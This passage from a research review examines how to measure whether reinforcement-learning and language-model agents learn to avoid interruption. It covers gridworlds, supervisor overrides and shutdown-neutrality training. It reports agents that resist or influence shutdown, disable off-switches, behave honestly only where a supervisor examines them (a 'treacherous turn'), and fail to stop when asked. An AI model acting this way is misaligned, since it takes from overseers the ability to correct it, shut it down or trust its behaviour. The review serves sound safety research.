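| 2 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| 14 | 10% | 18% |
| 42 | 30% | 47% |

The last column treats the 100-step limit as a termination. If the algorithm treats it as a truncation, it assigns the stop a value as though the agent would keep losing a point per step forever, and the threshold for six extra steps falls from 8.0 to 5.9 per cent. The experimenter has to calculate the prediction for the objective the agent was trained on.

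The formula allows a dose-response test, in which the experimenter trains separate groups with different values of p and k. If the agents are responding to lost reward, few should take the detour when p is below the threshold and most should take it when p is above, and the threshold should rise as the detour gets longer. If lost practice is the cause, the effect should grow with p but depend much less on k. An agent that avoids stops more than the lost reward justifies would take detours that reduce its expected reward, such as six extra steps to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a stop.

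In practice, the switch will not be sharp. At p = 5 per cent, the six-step detour is better by only 1 point on average, while the reward from the direct path has a standard deviation of about 30 points, so an agent would need around 900 crossings to estimate the average to within a point. At p = 20 per cent, the detour is better by 22 points, and seven crossings are enough to show this. Testing well above and well below the threshold is therefore more informative than testing close to it.

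A fixed learning rate can produce detours below the threshold, so they are not always a sign of aversion. Suppose an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each route and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result. A single stop lowers its estimate for the direct path from 40 to 26, which is below the detour's 34. The agent then needs nine successful crossings to raise the estimate above 34. If it enters the direct path only through random exploration, in 2.5 per cent of episodes, this takes about 360 episodes. Even if only 1 per cent of crossings lead to a stop, the agent will spend roughly three quarters of its episodes on a detour that isn't worth taking. A learning rate that shrinks over time removes this effect.

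An agent may also fail to take a worthwhile detour because it hasn't discovered the detour. Suppose the button that disables the stop is three cells off the direct path, so the detour adds six steps. An agent that usually follows the path but moves randomly 10 per cent of the time has a 1 in 40 chance of taking any particular wrong step, and a 1 in 64,000 chance of taking three such steps in a row. Lengthening the detour therefore makes it harder to discover as well as less worthwhile. Researchers can separate the two effects by starting some of every group's training episodes next to the button.

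### Moving the stop

In a relocation test, the experimenter trains one group with the stop in the left-hand corridor and another with the stop in the right-hand corridor. These invented figures show the share of episodes in which agents use the left-hand corridor:

| | Never stopped | Stopped on the left | Stopped on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to where stops occur | 70% | 20% | 95% |
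| General effect of stops on learning | 70% | 40% | 40% |

An experimenter who tested only the left-hand stop would see agents use the left-hand corridor less in both rows. In the first row, the agents move away from the stop wherever it is. In the second, moving the stop makes no difference, so its location can't be the cause. Yoked controls test something similar by using stops that aren't tied to any particular place.

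Moving the stop can't rule out lost practice as the explanation, because agents get less practice wherever the stop is. But it can show whether they are avoiding the stop or a hazard that stays in place. If the agents still avoid the left-hand corridor after the stop has moved to the right, something else on the left is probably keeping them away.

The experimenter has to move the condition that triggers the stop, which may not be where the agent halts. Pronovost and colleagues tested stops delayed by a fixed number of steps, as a person's might be. For an algorithm that learned only from the stops, the rate of successful landings fell from 62 per cent with no delay to 1 per cent with a delay of 32 steps. They attribute the fall to the difficulty of working out which earlier behaviour had caused the stop. An agent with this difficulty might avoid the wrong place.

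A second version of the test moves the stop after training without letting the agent relearn. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) discusses a similar test in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent should collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent ignored it and continued to the end. Agents trained with the coin in many different places did collect it.

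An agent trained with the stop always in the same cell may have learned to avoid that cell, whatever is in it. If the stop is moved and the agent still avoids the old cell but walks through the new one, it has learned a route. If the stop was visible and appeared in many places during training, and the agent also goes around it in unfamiliar places, the agent has learned something about the stop itself.

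### Replacing the stop with a hazard

To find out whether agents respond to stops in particular, an experimenter can replace the stop with a pit that traps the agent with the same probability and takes away the same number of points. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an argument by Turner and colleagues that reward-maximizing agents tend to avoid any state they can never leave, because it removes their other options. Shutdown and a pit are both such states, so the argument is a theoretical reason to expect similar behaviour in both cases.

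The result depends on how the program carries out the stop. If the environment only holds the agent in place, and the agent can't observe any difference between a stop and a pit, the two tasks are mathematically the same. Agents must then behave the same way in both, apart from chance, so the test can't distinguish avoidance of interruption from an ordinary change of route.

If the stop is a correctly recorded override, ordinary Sarsa should avoid both the stop and the pit, but Q-learning should avoid only the pit. That result would show that the Q-learning agent can learn to take a worthwhile detour, and that its indifference is specific to overrides. Comparing the two is a useful check on any claim that an algorithm is safely interruptible, because an agent that avoids neither may just be a poor learner.

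A pit reduces the agent's practice beyond the tile as much as a stop does. We can separate the effects of lost reward and lost practice by adding a third group that loses points as a toll on every crossing and then continues. With L at 10 and p at 50 per cent, the equivalent toll is 70 points. If agents avoid the stop and the pit but not the toll, lost practice is the likely cause. If they avoid all three equally, they are probably responding to the lost reward.

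A more direct test is possible with agents that can distinguish stops from pits. The experimenter could add a button that disables the stop and a plank that covers the pit, place them at equal distances from the path, and vary that distance. If an agent will walk up to 20 extra steps to the button but only up to 6 to the plank, when each prevents the same loss of reward, it is responding to something about the stop other than the lost reward. None of the published gridworld experiments has included this comparison.

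### Matching agents on success and retraining without stops

Matching the groups by performance controls for differences in learning speed. The experimenter compares them when both reach the goal in, say, 95 per cent of test episodes with interruptions switched off, rather than after a million steps each. If the routes differed only because the interrupted agents learned faster or slower, the difference should disappear.

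The experimenter should match agents on how often they reach the goal, not on total reward. With a direct path of 10 steps and a detour of 16, a perfect direct run scores 40 and a perfect detour scores 34, so matching on reward would pair the best avoiding agents with baseline agents that still make mistakes. Some interrupted agents may never reach a 95 per cent success rate, perhaps because the stops prevented them from learning, so the experimenter should report how many were left out. Plotting each run's detour share against its success rate avoids choosing a single cut-off.

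Another test is to switch the stops off and continue training. Agents that were avoiding lost reward should return to the direct path, but only after trying it again, so an agent that no longer explores will never return. Suppose stops on half of all crossings have lowered an agent's estimate for the direct path to −30, and each new crossing moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result. The agent needs 24 successful crossings before the direct path looks better than the detour. If it enters the path in 2.5 per cent of episodes, this takes about 960 episodes.

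A detour that persists after the stops have ended is weak evidence of a lasting aversion. The experimenter should start some retraining episodes inside the corridor so that the agent experiences crossings without a stop. If the agent still takes the detour after hundreds of such crossings, lost reward and lost practice become unlikely explanations. A remaining hazard could still explain the detour, and so could equally rewarding routes, since the agent would then have no incentive to return to its old path.

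The main predictions are:

| Explanation | Higher p or longer detour | Stop moved | Pit instead of stop | Retraining without stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reward | Switch near k = p(150 − L) | Avoidance follows the stop | Same avoidance, unless the algorithm ignores overrides | Detour fades after new crossings |
| Lost practice | Effect grows with p, depends little on k | Avoidance follows the stop | Same change | Detour fades with practice |
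| Faster or slower learning | Effect depends on p and shrinks with longer training | Little change | Similar change if the pit also shortens episodes | Groups converge |
| Hazard in the same place | Little effect of p | Agents avoid the old place | Little change | Detour remains |
| Tied routes | Any p can tip the choice, a small k reverses it | Avoidance may follow the stop | Any cost can tip the choice | Detour may remain |
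| Aversion beyond cost | Detours when k is well above p(150 − L) | Avoidance follows the stop | Less avoidance of the pit | Detour may remain |

No single column distinguishes between all six explanations, and several causes can operate at once. The first two rows differ mainly in how the effect depends on k and in the result with a toll.

### Two meanings of avoidance

Researchers also disagree about which of these explanations should count as avoidance. Orseau and Armstrong treat lost exploration and altered learning as two parts of one problem. For them, any lasting response to interruptions that reduces reward on the original task is a failure, whatever the cause. A robot that stays indoors because it had too little practice in the yard fails in the same way as one that stays indoors because being stopped reduced its reward.

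In a narrower sense, "avoidance" covers only behaviour meant to influence whether the interruption happens. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes Elliott Thornley's formulation, in which an agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, should not "try to prevent or cause" the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad's version keeps the rule against preventing shutdown requests but drops the rule against causing them, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Neither version covers an agent that changes its route for unrelated reasons.

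It is hard to define what it means for a program to "try" to avoid interruption. Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intends an outcome of its action when another action would be just as good if that other action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one of their examples, a robot fetching coffee resists being switched off along the way. It would not resist if no one could switch it off, so it intended to avoid being switched off. To apply this test in the off-switch gridworld, the experimenter would disable the interruption, make this visible to the agent, and see whether it still went to the button.

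The test has two limits. First, an agent that cannot recognize the change, or has never learned what to do after it, may continue to the button out of habit. Ward and colleagues prove that behaviour reveals intention in their sense only for agents that respond optimally to every such change. Second, an agent may have more than one sufficient reason for its route. Suppose a six-step detour avoids a stop that would lose the agent 8 points on average, and also passes a coin worth 8 points. The agent would still take the detour if we only removed the stop, or only gave it the coin whichever route it took. It would change its route only if we did both, so the full definition considers sets of outcomes together.

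The test is also broader than it first appears. The warehouse robot that stays indoors would go out if no one could stop it there, so it intends to avoid the stop, even though it never touches the switch. A still narrower reading would count only interference with the mechanism. These readings classify the same behaviour differently:

| Behaviour | Failure for Orseau and Armstrong | Intended, for Ward and colleagues | Aimed at the mechanism |
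|---|---|---|---|
| Stays indoors because stops reduce its reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stays indoors for lack of practice outside | Yes, if it lasts | No | No |
| Picks the corridor without stops when both are equally long | No | Yes | No |
| Walks extra steps to disable the stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the broad reading, the most important tests are matching on success and longer training with the stops still on, because they show whether the change lasts. The experimenter also has to measure how much reward the agent loses through the change when the stops are off. It doesn't matter whether the agent would avoid a pit as readily. Retraining without stops can't rule out avoidance either, because the definition requires the agent to learn the right policy while people continue to interrupt it.

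If avoidance is defined by the agent's reasons, the dose-response test, relocation and disconnecting the stop matter more. Testing for interference with the mechanism also requires a control, which is a second button that is equally far from the path and does nothing. An agent that visits both buttons equally often has learned a route or a preference for buttons. If it visits only the working button, and no longer does so once the stop is disconnected, it is using the button to prevent the stop.

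An agent can reliably prevent its own shutdown without placing any special value on staying switched on. Thorstad describes a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent someone from pressing it or press it itself. The theorem makes several standard assumptions about rational choice and also assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about tampering with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the press. An agent that disables a switch as readily as it covers a pit of equal cost can therefore pass the cost-matched test for special aversion and still leave the operator without a working switch.

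## Which kinds of avoidance leave visits and routes unchanged?

An agent can avoid interruption by changing what it does in an interruptible state while entering that state as often as before. Its visit difference is then zero, even though the interruptions have changed its policy. Similarly, a driver who knows that a road has a speed camera can take another road or slow down on the same one. Counting the cars on each road would reveal only the change of road.

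### Two ways to escape an override

Langlois and Everitt attribute these responses to two incentives. The adversarial state incentive favours steering towards states where overrides constrain the agent less, while the adversarial policy incentive favours policies that escape the override in the current step. Such a policy might choose only actions that don't trigger the override. If a supervisor inspects the agent's network before letting it act, training might also shape the network to look easy to interpret when it isn't.

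The formal definitions use a causal diagram in which the override rule affects the agent's reward along two paths, first by replacing some of the agent's actions and second by influencing which policy the training selects. If the two paths can meet at an action before the second has passed through any state, the algorithm has a policy incentive. If they can meet at a state or later, it has a state incentive.

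One of Langlois and Everitt's test environments has a single state, so visits and routes can't change. The agent chooses one of three levers, worth 1, 0 and −1 points, and the override favours levers that the policy gives a low probability. An agent that always proposes the best lever earns −0.46 on average, while one that always proposes the worst earns 0.46.

The same can happen in larger environments. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves that two policies can act differently and still have identical state occupancies, because different actions may lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. A difference in occupancy within a given environment does still imply a difference in actions.

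In a spacecraft simulation by Pronovost and colleagues, agents responded in two ways to being stopped for descending too fast. The agent trained only to avoid these stops stayed away from the ground. Agents trained with the researchers' own method, which also kept them close to an earlier, partly competent policy, landed without being stopped. When the researchers extended the stop rule in one test to cover speeds that their expert program used, these agents approached the landing area more slowly than either the expert or the earlier policy, and some circled back for a second attempt. Counting visits to the landing area would reveal the first agent's avoidance but not the other agents' slower approach.

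This supervisor wants a slow landing. In other tasks, an agent can satisfy the supervisor's check and still do what the check was meant to prevent.

### The three-state experiment

Langlois and Everitt's test with a choice between reality and simulation is an example. Its three states are the initial choice, the simulation and reality, and the last two have these rewards:

| Action | Reward in the simulation | Reward in reality |
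|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 2 |
| Exploit | 1 | 3 |
| Abort | −3 | −3 |

In reality, the supervisor forces the agent to abort if its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. The environment reverses 10 per cent of initial choices.

After 10 million steps, all 100 runs of an algorithm had produced the same policy, which chose the actions below with a probability above 99 per cent. The last three columns follow from these policies if we treat the actions as certain:

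| Algorithm | Initial choice | In the simulation | In reality | Visit rate for reality | Interruptions per visit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | 90% | 100% | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 10% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 90% | 0% | 2.7 |

Q-learning estimates the value of choosing reality as though the agent could exploit the flaw there, which gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Empirical Sarsa includes the forced aborts in its estimate and chooses the simulation. It still exploits the flaw in the simulation, because that action earns 1 point there and its estimate for the action doesn't include the aborts that the same habit causes in reality. The evolution strategy compares whole policies by their total reward, and the policy that is honest only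 in the simulation earns more than the 1.8 from completing the task honestly in both places.

Langlois and Everitt didn't train an uninterrupted baseline, but the best policy without the supervisor would be the one Q-learning learned. Compared with that policy, Empirical Sarsa has a visit difference of 80 percentage points, while Q-learning and the evolution strategy both have zero. A route measure therefore gives Q-learning and the evolution strategy the same score, although only the evolution strategy had adapted to the supervisor. Comparing rewards with the supervisor switched off would also reveal little, since the evolution strategy's policy would earn 2.7 and the baseline 2.8.

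Langlois and Everitt call the evolution strategy's policy a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well under examination so that it can misbehave when more is at stake. They measured which action each policy preferred in three states. The evolution strategy's policy was a table with one number per action in each state, and the algorithm selected it by total reward, so the result doesn't show that the agent had any model of a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor keeps catching those agents and the flaw in the reward is obvious.

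### Measuring what agents do during a visit

An experimenter can detect this kind of adaptation by measuring how often visits lead to a stop:

interruption rate per visit = (visits to the interruptible state in which a stop occurs) ÷ (all visits to that state)

Pronovost and colleagues report a related figure, the share of test episodes with at least one stop. That share falls when an agent stays away or behaves differently on arrival. If an episode contains at most one visit, the share equals the visit rate multiplied by the interruption rate per visit. This is 10% × 100% = 10% for Empirical Sarsa and 90% × 0% = 0% for the evolution strategy. Reporting the two factors separately shows which one changed.

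Uninterrupted agents have no stops to count, so the experimenter can run the supervisor's rule in the background during their test and log each stop it would have triggered. A human supervisor could mark the same moments on recordings without knowing each agent's group.

A low rate per visit doesn't show how the agent achieved it or whether the agent has stopped doing what the supervisor objects to. A robot can lower its rate by hurrying across the yard, which leaves its risk per step unchanged, or by entering only when the operator is busy, which leaves its behaviour in the yard unchanged. The evolution strategy has a rate of zero even though it exploits the flaw on nearly every visit to reality.

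Action frequencies can fill part of this gap, but the experimenter has to record them in the right states. Outside the simulation, Q-learning and the evolution strategy both try to exploit the flaw. Their policies differ only in the simulation, where nobody interrupts them. The comparison therefore has to cover the states the supervisor examines as well as those where it intervenes.

The log should also record both the action the policy proposes and the action the agent executes, which Conrad and colleagues keep separate in their model of drone overrides. Q-learning proposes to exploit the flaw in reality, but the executed action is always to abort. If the log recorded only executed actions, Q-learning would look like the agent that had changed its behaviour.

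Even complete action frequencies don't show the order of actions. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) points out that policies with the same occupancy for every state and action can produce different sequences. Suppose a robot makes two moves on each visit to the yard, and the operator stops it after two fast moves in a row. If the robot chooses each speed by a coin flip, the operator stops it on a quarter of its visits. If it instead makes one fast move and one slow move, in random order, the operator never stops it. In both cases, half of its first moves and half of its second moves are fast, so the action frequencies are the same.

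Counting pairs of successive actions would reveal the difference in this example, but a stop rule that depends on longer sequences requires counting those longer sequences. With four possible actions, there are 16 pairs and 1,024 sequences of five.

### Too few interruptions to learn from

Agents may also show no avoidance because they were stopped too rarely in training. Suppose 1 per cent of corridor crossings lead to a stop, and each agent crosses the corridor 200 times during training. Agents are then stopped twice on average, and about 13 per cent are never stopped. A comparison with low power can miss avoidance that exists, but these agents may not have developed any yet. Training more agents in the same way would only show their lack of avoidance more precisely.

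Overrides can limit what an agent experiences. Langlois and Everitt prove their results only for agents that execute every action in every state infinitely often, and they note that random exploration no longer guarantees this when a supervisor can replace the exploratory action. In the three-state test, a Q-learning agent that has learned to exploit the flaw gets past the supervisor on only about 7 per cent of its visits to reality, when random exploration changes its simulated action. Without that exploration, the supervisor would block every visit.

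The spacing of the stops may matter as well as their number. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021) trained agents to choose a partner for a joint task worth up to 50 points. In some conditions, most potential partners never cooperated, so most meetings earned nothing whatever the agent did. They lengthened the episodes so that a full-length episode would still offer an expected 100 cooperative partners, and ran each condition 24 times.

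When every partner was willing to cooperate, an evolution strategy and two versions of PPO all came close to the maximum score. When only one in ten was willing, the evolution strategy still averaged 46.2 points, but PPO averaged 35.7 with a large network and 24.9 with a small one. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute PPO's decline to the many learning steps without any reward. Their rare events were opportunities rather than stops, so the result may not carry over directly, but it is a reason to report the number of stops per training step as well as per run.

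Grouping the agents afterwards by how many stops they received would be misleading. An agent that learns to avoid the corridor after three stops will receive few more, while one that never learns will keep being stopped, so fewer stops could appear to cause avoidance. Assigning each group of runs a different stop probability in advance removes this problem.

Replacing the stop with a pit that loses the agents as much reward can also help show whether they ignore the stop because they have too little experience of it. If they learn to avoid a pit with the same position and frequency, that explanation is less likely. A version of this test based on Langlois and Everitt's whisky maze could change only how the software records events. They expect Q-learning to avoid the whisky if the program treats the random moves that follow a drink as part of the environment instead of as overrides.

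The check has to match the kind of avoidance. A pit that an agent can walk around tests only whether the agent can learn a new route. To test whether it can learn to act differently in the same place, the hazard must depend on its actions, like a floor that gives way only under a fast-moving robot. Even then, satisfying a supervisor may be harder to learn than avoiding a hazard. In the three-state test, the evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training than the other algorithms to find its policy, so testing it earlier in training could have missed the adaptation.

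### State descriptions that are too coarse

Sometimes the agent changes its route, but the log records the old and new routes identically. In the off-switch gridworld, for example, positions alone can't show whether the button has disabled the stop. Similarly, a log that records only whether the spacecraft is near the ground doesn't distinguish slow descents from the fast ones that trigger a stop. If the log includes speed, the slow landing appears as a change in visits, because the agent is no longer ever both low and fast. Whether avoidance counts as a change in states or in actions therefore depends partly on how the experimenter describes the states.

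Even a complete log of what the agent observes may be too coarse to show which states it visited. In an example from *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011), two states give the same sensor reading, blue. Q-learning can't tell them apart and learns to always enter blue states. The evolutionary method finds policies that enter the good blue state and avoid the bad one, although the agent still can't distinguish them. A log of sensor readings would record either state as blue, so a count of blue readings couldn't show which one an agent had entered.

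The order of the readings can sometimes reveal the difference. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) describes a world with a treasure room and a tiger room, which both look dark from the inside. The agent is equally likely to start in either room or at either door, and it can never leave a room. If it always enters the room in front of it, it ends up with the tiger half the time. If it first switches doors whenever it starts at the tiger room's door, it ends up with the tiger a quarter of the time. The visit rate for "dark" is 100 per cent in both cases, but the reading just before "dark" shows which door the agent used.

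In a simulator, the experimenter can log the full state instead of the agent's observations. The log should also include whatever the supervisor can see. Conrad and colleagues note that an onboard collision-avoidance system may detect hazards missing from the navigation software's data. If the log omits those hazards, visits that lead to a stop may look identical to visits that don't.

Finer descriptions divide the same visits among more states and require more comparisons. They may still leave out the agent's memory, which can hold information about earlier stops. Before training, the experimenter can check the description with two scripted agents, one that takes the ordinary route and one that takes a known detour. If their logs give the same counts, the description needs more detail. This check covers only the detours the experimenter thought to script.

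## How can visits and routes be measured in language-model agents?

A language-model agent does its work in text. At each step the model receives the task and the results so far and writes what to do next, usually as a tool call, which is a structured command that opens a file, runs a program or sends a message. The agent has no position in a maze, but a log of its tool calls shows which stages it passed through and in what order. An experimenter can apply the same measures once each term has an equivalent:

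| In a gridworld | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| State | A stage of the task, or the type of the latest tool call |
| Route | A sequence of tool calls |
| Interruptible state | A point where a stop request can arrive, such as a check-in or a message inbox |
| Decision state | The point where the agent can check in or carry on |
| Visit rate | The share of tasks in which the agent checks in at least once |

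Visit rates are informative only if stop requests reach the agent at particular points. If an operator can end the program at any moment, every step is interruptible and every agent has a visit rate of 100 per cent. Avoidance could then be visible only in how long the agent takes or what it does.

### A coding agent that can report before a long job

Suppose a coding agent repairs a program and then runs a two-hour test. The agent is instructed to send a progress report before starting any job longer than an hour, and a supervisor who reads the report may cancel the task. The agent enters the interruptible state when it sends the report. It is in the decision state after it finishes the repair and before it starts the test. The route that avoids the interruption is to start the test without reporting.

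To find out what stops do, the experimenter would train two groups of agents from the same starting model on the same tasks. In one group, the supervisor cancels 30 per cent of reported jobs at random. In the baseline, the supervisor acknowledges every report and never cancels. Suppose that a successful repair earns 1 point, that 60 per cent of repairs succeed, and that sending a report earns 0.05 points. The average rewards are:

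- reporting, no cancellations: 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65
- reporting, 30 per cent cancelled: 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.47
- not reporting: 0.60

Skipping the report gives a higher expected reward once the supervisor cancels more than 8.3 per cent of jobs (0.05 ÷ 0.6). Without the small reward for reporting, the baseline agents would expect the same reward from both routes.

After training, the experimenter gives both groups the same 1,000 tasks with cancellations switched off. The results might look like this:

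| | Baseline | Trained with stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that reach the decision state | 800 | 700 |
| Tasks with a report before the job | 720 | 350 |
| Visit rate over all tasks | 72% | 35% |
| Visit rate where the agent had a choice | 90% | 50% |

The visit difference is 37 percentage points over all tasks and 40 over tasks where the agents had a choice. The fall from 800 to 700 needs a separate explanation. The agents trained with stops may be worse at repairing programs, or they may have learned to split the two-hour test into 50-minute pieces, which need no report. Counting jobs that fall just under the one-hour limit would help distinguish between these explanations.

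How the training software scores a cancelled task also matters. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a training episode for a language model typically ends, and the reward is given, when the model finishes its response. A cancelled task with no reward therefore resembles a termination, and Pronovost and colleagues found that termination was enough to teach avoidance without any penalty. For a third group of agents, the experimenter could finish each cancelled task out of the agent's sight and award the score it would have earned. Those agents would experience the same cancellations but, on average, lose no reward from them.

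As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained language models with and without interruptions and compared how often they enter the places where someone can stop them. The drone training of Conrad and colleagues includes overrides, but the program decides at the start of each episode whether and when one will occur, so a drone can't make an override less likely by flying somewhere else. A closer analogue is ThinkPrune, a method described in the same review of language-model training. It gives no reward to any response longer than a fixed limit and lowers the limit in stages. The model learns to avoid the cut-off by reasoning more briefly, though in this case the designers want it to.

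### Training language models to be neutral about shutdown

The nearest controlled comparison comes from Cullen and colleagues, who trained game-playing agents to have no preference about when they are shut down. In the April 2026 version of their work, they also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of gridworlds. In each one, the model could press a button that delays shutdown, which gives access to a more valuable coin, or leave the button alone. One group of models received a reward equal to the coin's value. The other group was trained with DReST, which gives a smaller reward for an episode length the model has chosen often.

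Each group had five training runs. On 1,000 new descriptions, the ordinary models pressed the button every time. The DReST models pressed it 436 times and left it alone 564 times, taking the best coin available in both cases.

The researchers then gave the models 100 prompts about a human overseer who would decide when to shut them down. In their example prompt, the model could accept the default or influence the overseer:

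| | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if early | Coins if late | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 90% | 21 | 46 | 23.5 |
| Influence the overseer | 25% | 8 | 30 | 24.5 |

A model that influences the overseer gets fewer coins whether shutdown comes early or late, but late shutdown becomes so much more likely that the average number of coins rises by 1. The ordinary models chose to influence the overseer on 91 per cent of prompts, and the DReST models did so on 47 per cent.

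The reward probably caused the 44-point difference, because both groups started from the same model and trained on the same kind of prompt. But every model trained on scenarios with an early shutdown, so finding out what those shutdowns taught the ordinary models would require another group whose scenarios always ran to the end. The prompt also states that influencing the overseer has the higher expected value, so a model trained to collect the most coins could choose to influence the overseer without giving any weight to oversight.

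A later version of the study uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compares each with itself before DReST training. The training set has 2,048 prompts from 40 families of tasks. In the final test, 500 prompts of a new kind let the model pay to influence when shutdown happens. The researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
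|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which it was the likeliest option | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The mean probability of influencing shutdown roughly halves, while the share of prompts on which it is the most likely option falls almost to zero. With two options, influencing shutdown is the most likely only if its probability is above 0.5. Suppose a model gives it a probability of 0.8 on half of the prompts and 0.2 on the rest. The mean and the share are then both 0.5. If training lowers these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.15, the mean falls to 0.3 but the share falls to zero.

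Something similar must have happened to Qwen. After training, its probability of influencing shutdown was above 0.5 on only about 1 per cent of prompts, but the mean was 0.30. The probability must therefore have been between 0.1 and 0.5 on nearly half of the prompts or more. Which figure matters depends on how the operator runs the model. If the program always takes the most likely option, Qwen will influence shutdown on about 1 prompt in 100. If it samples from the model's probabilities, as language-model agents often do, Qwen will influence shutdown on about 30 in 100. An agent that was neutral in the researchers' sense would never give anything up to influence shutdown, so the mean shows how far the trained models still are from neutrality.

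Three sets of control prompts tested whether the models had simply learned to reject the option of influencing shutdown. Qwen still favoured influencing shutdown when doing so earned more for every episode length, and was close to indifferent when it lost nothing by doing so. Llama became reluctant in both cases, so part of its fall probably reflects a general reluctance to influence shutdown. The comparison is with the models before any of this training, so it can't separate the effect of the DReST reward from the effect of practice on similar prompts.

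### Requests inserted into recorded runs

Testing finished models is much cheaper than training new ones. *ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it at a random point, adds a request to stop and asks a model to continue. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. The study combines seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six requests and ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

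The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, at 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. On SWE-bench, failures to stop rose from 0.3 per cent when the request came in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2 per cent when it came in the last tenth, where models more often replied that they had nearly finished.

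These figures measure what a model does after the shutdown request arrives. Every model has a visit rate of 100 per cent, because the experimenter puts the request into the conversation regardless of what the model would have done. *ShutdownMod* acknowledges that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. The seven models also differ in size and training data, among other things, and none has an otherwise identical version trained without interruptions for comparison, so the differences between their results can't be attributed to interruptions in training.

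*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) compares interrupted runs with matched uninterrupted ones. It tested six models on 165 tasks on simulated websites, such as shopping or finding a route on a map. In the interrupted runs, a user sent a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. The program first ran each task without the message, then replayed that run to 60 per cent of its length, inserted the message and let the model continue.

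When the user added a requirement, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, but the models wrote 38 to 1,699 more tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. Someone who counted only actions would have concluded that the added requirement had almost no effect on how the models worked.

The matched runs, like the paired drone flights with and without an override, show how a message affects one episode of a finished model. They can't show what a model would learn from many such messages, because nobody retrained it. The messages also contain information that the task requires. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 42 per cent of tasks with three messages and 5 per cent with none, so training on these tasks would give a model an incentive to seek interruptions.

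### Labelling the steps

A gridworld program records which cell the agent is in, but someone has to decide what a language-model agent's tool call means. The tool's name is often not enough, because a useful label also depends on what the agent did earlier. *AgentLens* (2026) gives the example of an agent that opens a test file. The agent is probably exploring if it hasn't changed any code yet, but it may be checking its work if it has.

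Fixed rules can identify some of the visits and routes in an agent's run. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) sorts the steps of coding agents into 13 kinds by searching the text of each command and its result. The rules distinguish a first edit from a second edit of the same file, and a test that passed from one that failed. To compare agents that run in different software, *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) converts each step to a common format that gives the type of action and its target, such as a file. One run can then serve as the reference route for another.

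Rules are harder to write for behaviour that appears only in prose, such as hinting to a supervisor that a job is about to start. Researchers often ask a second language model to label such behaviour, with mixed results. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a model and a person labelled the same 56 steps. Their agreement on whether a step involved planning was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The person found planning in 11 steps and the model in 22.

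Labelling errors usually shrink a real difference. Suppose a labelling model recognizes 80 per cent of progress reports and wrongly detects one in 10 per cent of tasks without a report. True visit rates of 90 and 50 per cent would then be measured as 73 and 45 per cent, reducing the difference from 40 points to 28. Errors that differ between the groups are worse because they can look like avoidance. If agents trained with stops write shorter reports and the labelling model misses more of them, those agents will appear to avoid reporting even if they report as often as the others. The simplest remedy is to design the task so that the agent can report only through a dedicated tool, whose calls a program can count exactly.

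In *ShutdownMod*, when the model failed to stop on the benchmarks, it usually just issued its next command, without refusing or asking for a delay. Explicit refusals and postponements made up 17 per cent of the failures on SWE-bench and 29 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, so a search for them alone would have missed most of the failures.

Counts also vary with whether the agent succeeds. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) condenses logs into small diagrams of states and the moves between them. In one set of 500 coding runs, failed runs went through the editing loop 8.4 times on average, compared with 5.1 times for successful runs. Training with stops could change these counts just by lowering the success rate, which is another reason to match the groups on success.

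### Wording and tests that models recognize

A language model may respond to a small change of wording, whereas a maze looks the same to an agent however the experimenter describes it. On SWE-chat, the models in *ShutdownMod* carried on after 2.7 per cent of plain requests to stop and 0.3 per cent of messages that the task had been cancelled. In a version without signatures, the models carried on after a warning about the token budget in 31.1 per cent of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, ten times as often as after an order from a human overseer. One model treated the warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

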